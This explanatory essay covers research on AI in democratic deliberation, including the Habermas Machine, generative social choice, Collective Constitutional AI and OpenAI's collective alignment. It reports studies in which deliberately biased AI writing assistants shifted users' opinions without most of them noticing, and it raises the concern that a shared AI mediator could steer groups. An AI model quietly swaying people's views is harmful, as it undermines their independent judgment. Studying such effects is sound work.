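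Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the shift can't have come from combining different values. A developer who tests the moral judgments of a single agent may therefore wrongly predict those of a team of identical agents.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that some models became more willing to break norms, while others became more impartial between people. But in their results for individual models, impartiality did not rise significantly in any of the six, and it fell significantly in three. Researchers have not settled whether the shift is a mistake. Someone who thinks the single agents were too reluctant to accept harm could see the groups' judgments as an improvement.

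### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known attempt to use AI to find agreement among people is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A group might discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

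1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
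6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the group ranks the revised statements.
7. Everyone chooses between the winning statements from before and after the critiques.

The AI therefore holds a simulated election before the people hold a real one. It can use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and chooses any statement that beats all the others. If three statements beat each other in a circle, the method sets aside the narrowest victory. Unlike the Borda count, it prevents near-identical statements from affecting one another's chances.

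Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The election also lets designers decide explicitly how much each person counts. An earlier version of the system could maximise average approval or consider only the most dissatisfied person. Both options required comparing how strongly different people felt, which the election avoids by using rankings.

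Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with people by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The mediators were not professionals, and there was no critique stage, so the result doesn't show that the full system would beat an experienced mediator who could revise a draft.

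### Whose opinions moved

The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. In the main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so this equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

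Agreement didn't change in 75 other groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. But the Habermas Machine may not have been essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement won. Asking people to consider a shared statement could be enough. The researchers surveyed people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

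Critiques gave minorities more influence on the group statements, but people's own opinions moved on average towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a scale from 0 (the majority's average opinion) to 100 (the minority's). The initial statements were at about 29, matching the minority's average share of the group (29%). After the critiques, the statements moved to 36, so the minority had more influence on the text than its share would suggest. As opinions changed, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the sample, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

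This could be healthy persuasion, or people in the minority may have become more willing to give way once a statement acknowledged their concerns. We can't tell which from the position of a text.

The same team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Participants discussed nine questions in groups over three weekly sessions, and opinions on five of them shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

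Separate groups may have shifted their views in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing, but the AI mediator they shared may also have influenced them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the AI's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against a simple bias in the AI, but the check measures only which side a statement took, so it could miss the effect of a persuasive argument that the AI repeated in every group.

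### Objections to machine-made consensus

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a system named after him that optimises for agreement may conflict with his theory. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

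*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours AI-supported deliberation but warns that fair procedures may clash with people's wish to feel validated and avoid conflict. It calls for testing the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. The Habermas Machine was trained on participants' ratings and rankings, which rewarded statements people liked, whether or not they resolved anything.

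The system also doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The citizens' assembly likewise left out the usual expert testimony. If a group shares a false belief, the system could therefore produce a well-written statement of it.

Another difficulty is that the Habermas Machine experiments used groups of at most five people, though the researchers suggest that newer models could handle hundreds of opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well ordinary AI summaries represented 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model did worse at representing people who considered their own opinion a minority view. Those summaries didn't go through a simulated election, which might help,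 but the result is a reason to test the Habermas Machine on large groups before relying on it.

Some people may also stay away from deliberations facilitated by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part if AI was the facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run consultation about AI could therefore lose the people whose objections are most needed.

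*Habermolt*, a 2026 successor to the Habermas Machine, has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to reduce the effort of taking part. It points out that the Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back for each round. Delegation removes most of this work, but it also removes the chance for people to learn from one another. If a representative changes its position during a debate, the person it represents may not have been persuaded.

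### One statement or a representative set

Suppose 60 of 100 people want an AI assistant to be permissive and 40 want it to be cautious. A mediator might propose that it "should respect adults' choices while taking care with dangerous topics". Both groups could endorse this while still expecting quite different behavior from the assistant.

*Generative social choice* instead produces a set of statements that represents the group proportionally. With five statements and 100 people, each statement should represent 20 people. The basic procedure looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the set, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80. If each camp is fairly united, three statements will be permissive and two cautious.

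The method guarantees that if 20 people all rate the statements assigned to them below some level, there is no omitted statement that all 20 would rate at or above that level. This holds exactly only if the language model finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings perfectly, so researchers still have to ask people whether they feel represented.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) applied the approach to opinions about abortion in the US. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The same researchers asked 100 people about the personalisation of chatbots, and 93 of them felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements on that topic. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), reports that its sets of statements often included several that covered similar opinions. One reason was that many people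 had expressed only a few points, which a short statement could capture.

A representative set of statements shows where people disagree but doesn't settle the disagreements. It would suit a developer who wants to offer several versions of an assistant, or a legislature that wants to know what the public thinks. A developer who needs one rule for everybody would still have to choose between the permissive and cautious statements.

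### Public input on how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write a *constitution*, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used the online platform Polis. Participants voted on principles that others had proposed and could add their own, but could not reply to one another. They proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on fewer than 4% of the principles.

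Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To favour statements that had support in both groups, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains 70% of the voters. A statement with 90% support in that group and 30% in the other has 72% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This prevents the larger group from deciding everything, but it leaves out principles on which the groups sharply disagree.

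The public's constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a research model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable and helpful and had similar political leanings, but the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. The project's clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic used it as the source for a principle about respecting disability rights in the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

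OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gathered people's judgments without any discussion among them. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

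People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%. The 80% also partly reflects the reasoning model's earlier training on human preference data, which might have led it to agree with many people even if the Spec had been different.

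Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Considering such risks is reasonable for a developer, but it means the public had only an advisory role. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

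The project focused on preferences that people shared. OpenAI acknowledges that for some disagreements no single default would satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work might produce several defaults. The project changed the text of the Spec, but the announcement doesn't compare the behaviour of models trained before and after the change. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

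### How closely each design links people

| Design | What participants learn from one another | Who or what combines their views |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | Arguments, in conversation | A tally of private questionnaires |
| Habermas Machine | AI-written statements based on everyone's opinions | Simulated and real votes |
| Generative social choice | Little or nothing, since there is no discussion | An algorithm that selects a proportional set |
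| Collective Constitutional AI | A sample of other people's proposals | Votes, adjusted for opinion groups |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Nothing | Researchers, AI systems and company reviewers |

Participants in the Habermas Machine are linked only through a central AI, which puts each person two steps from every other. The rest of the group can't see anything the AI omits. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, members of a small group can notice when a moderator ignores someone and can object.

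OpenAI's participants couldn't influence one another, so their answers better reflect what people thought independently. But the participants also judged each case without weighing it against other goals. OpenAI gives the example of people ranking answers about erotica without considering children's safety. Collective Constitutional AI lies between these extremes, since people could come across a principle they hadn't thought of without having to defend their vote.

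### When AI changes the views it collects

Keeping people apart doesn't make their answers independent if they all use AI to write them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own answers to a later survey.

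Warning people about the bias may not help much. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people and found a similar shift in opinions on several social issues. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and telling them so before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. All these experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so we can't infer from the size of the shifts how far an ordinary assistant moves people's opinions.

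AI can also influence opinions as a member of a network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) placed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease on a five-by-five grid. In each of eight rounds, a person or the model Grok 4 Fast read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to agree with, and revised it. On a scale where 0 means that everyone takes the same position, the final spread of opinion was 0.45 with only people, 0.36 on average with only AI, and 0.20 with equal numbers of both.

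The mixed network reached the most agreement, partly because one side of the argument disappeared over the rounds. About 11 of the 25 starting statements had denied the link between red meat and disease. Whether losing these views was progress depends on the evidence about red meat, which the measure of agreement does not account for. On a question of values, the same result would mean that the views of a large minority had been lost.

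The experiment is too small to show whether the AI agents caused the difference between the human and mixed networks. Gaubert and colleagues ran each of those networks only once. Final spread across their 21 AI-only networks had a standard deviation of about 0.3, judging by the published confidence interval, so two networks of the same kind could easily differ by as much as the human and mixed ones did. The instructions also affected the spread, which averaged 0.57 when the researchers told AI agents to give their own opinion and 0.36 when they told them to give what the group would accept.

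A developer that invites the public to comment on how AI should behave could measure how AI help influences the comments by randomly assigning some contributors to write without it. The developer would also have to use a different AI, or people, to summarise some of the comments, because an assistant and a summariser built on the same model could be biased towards the same side.
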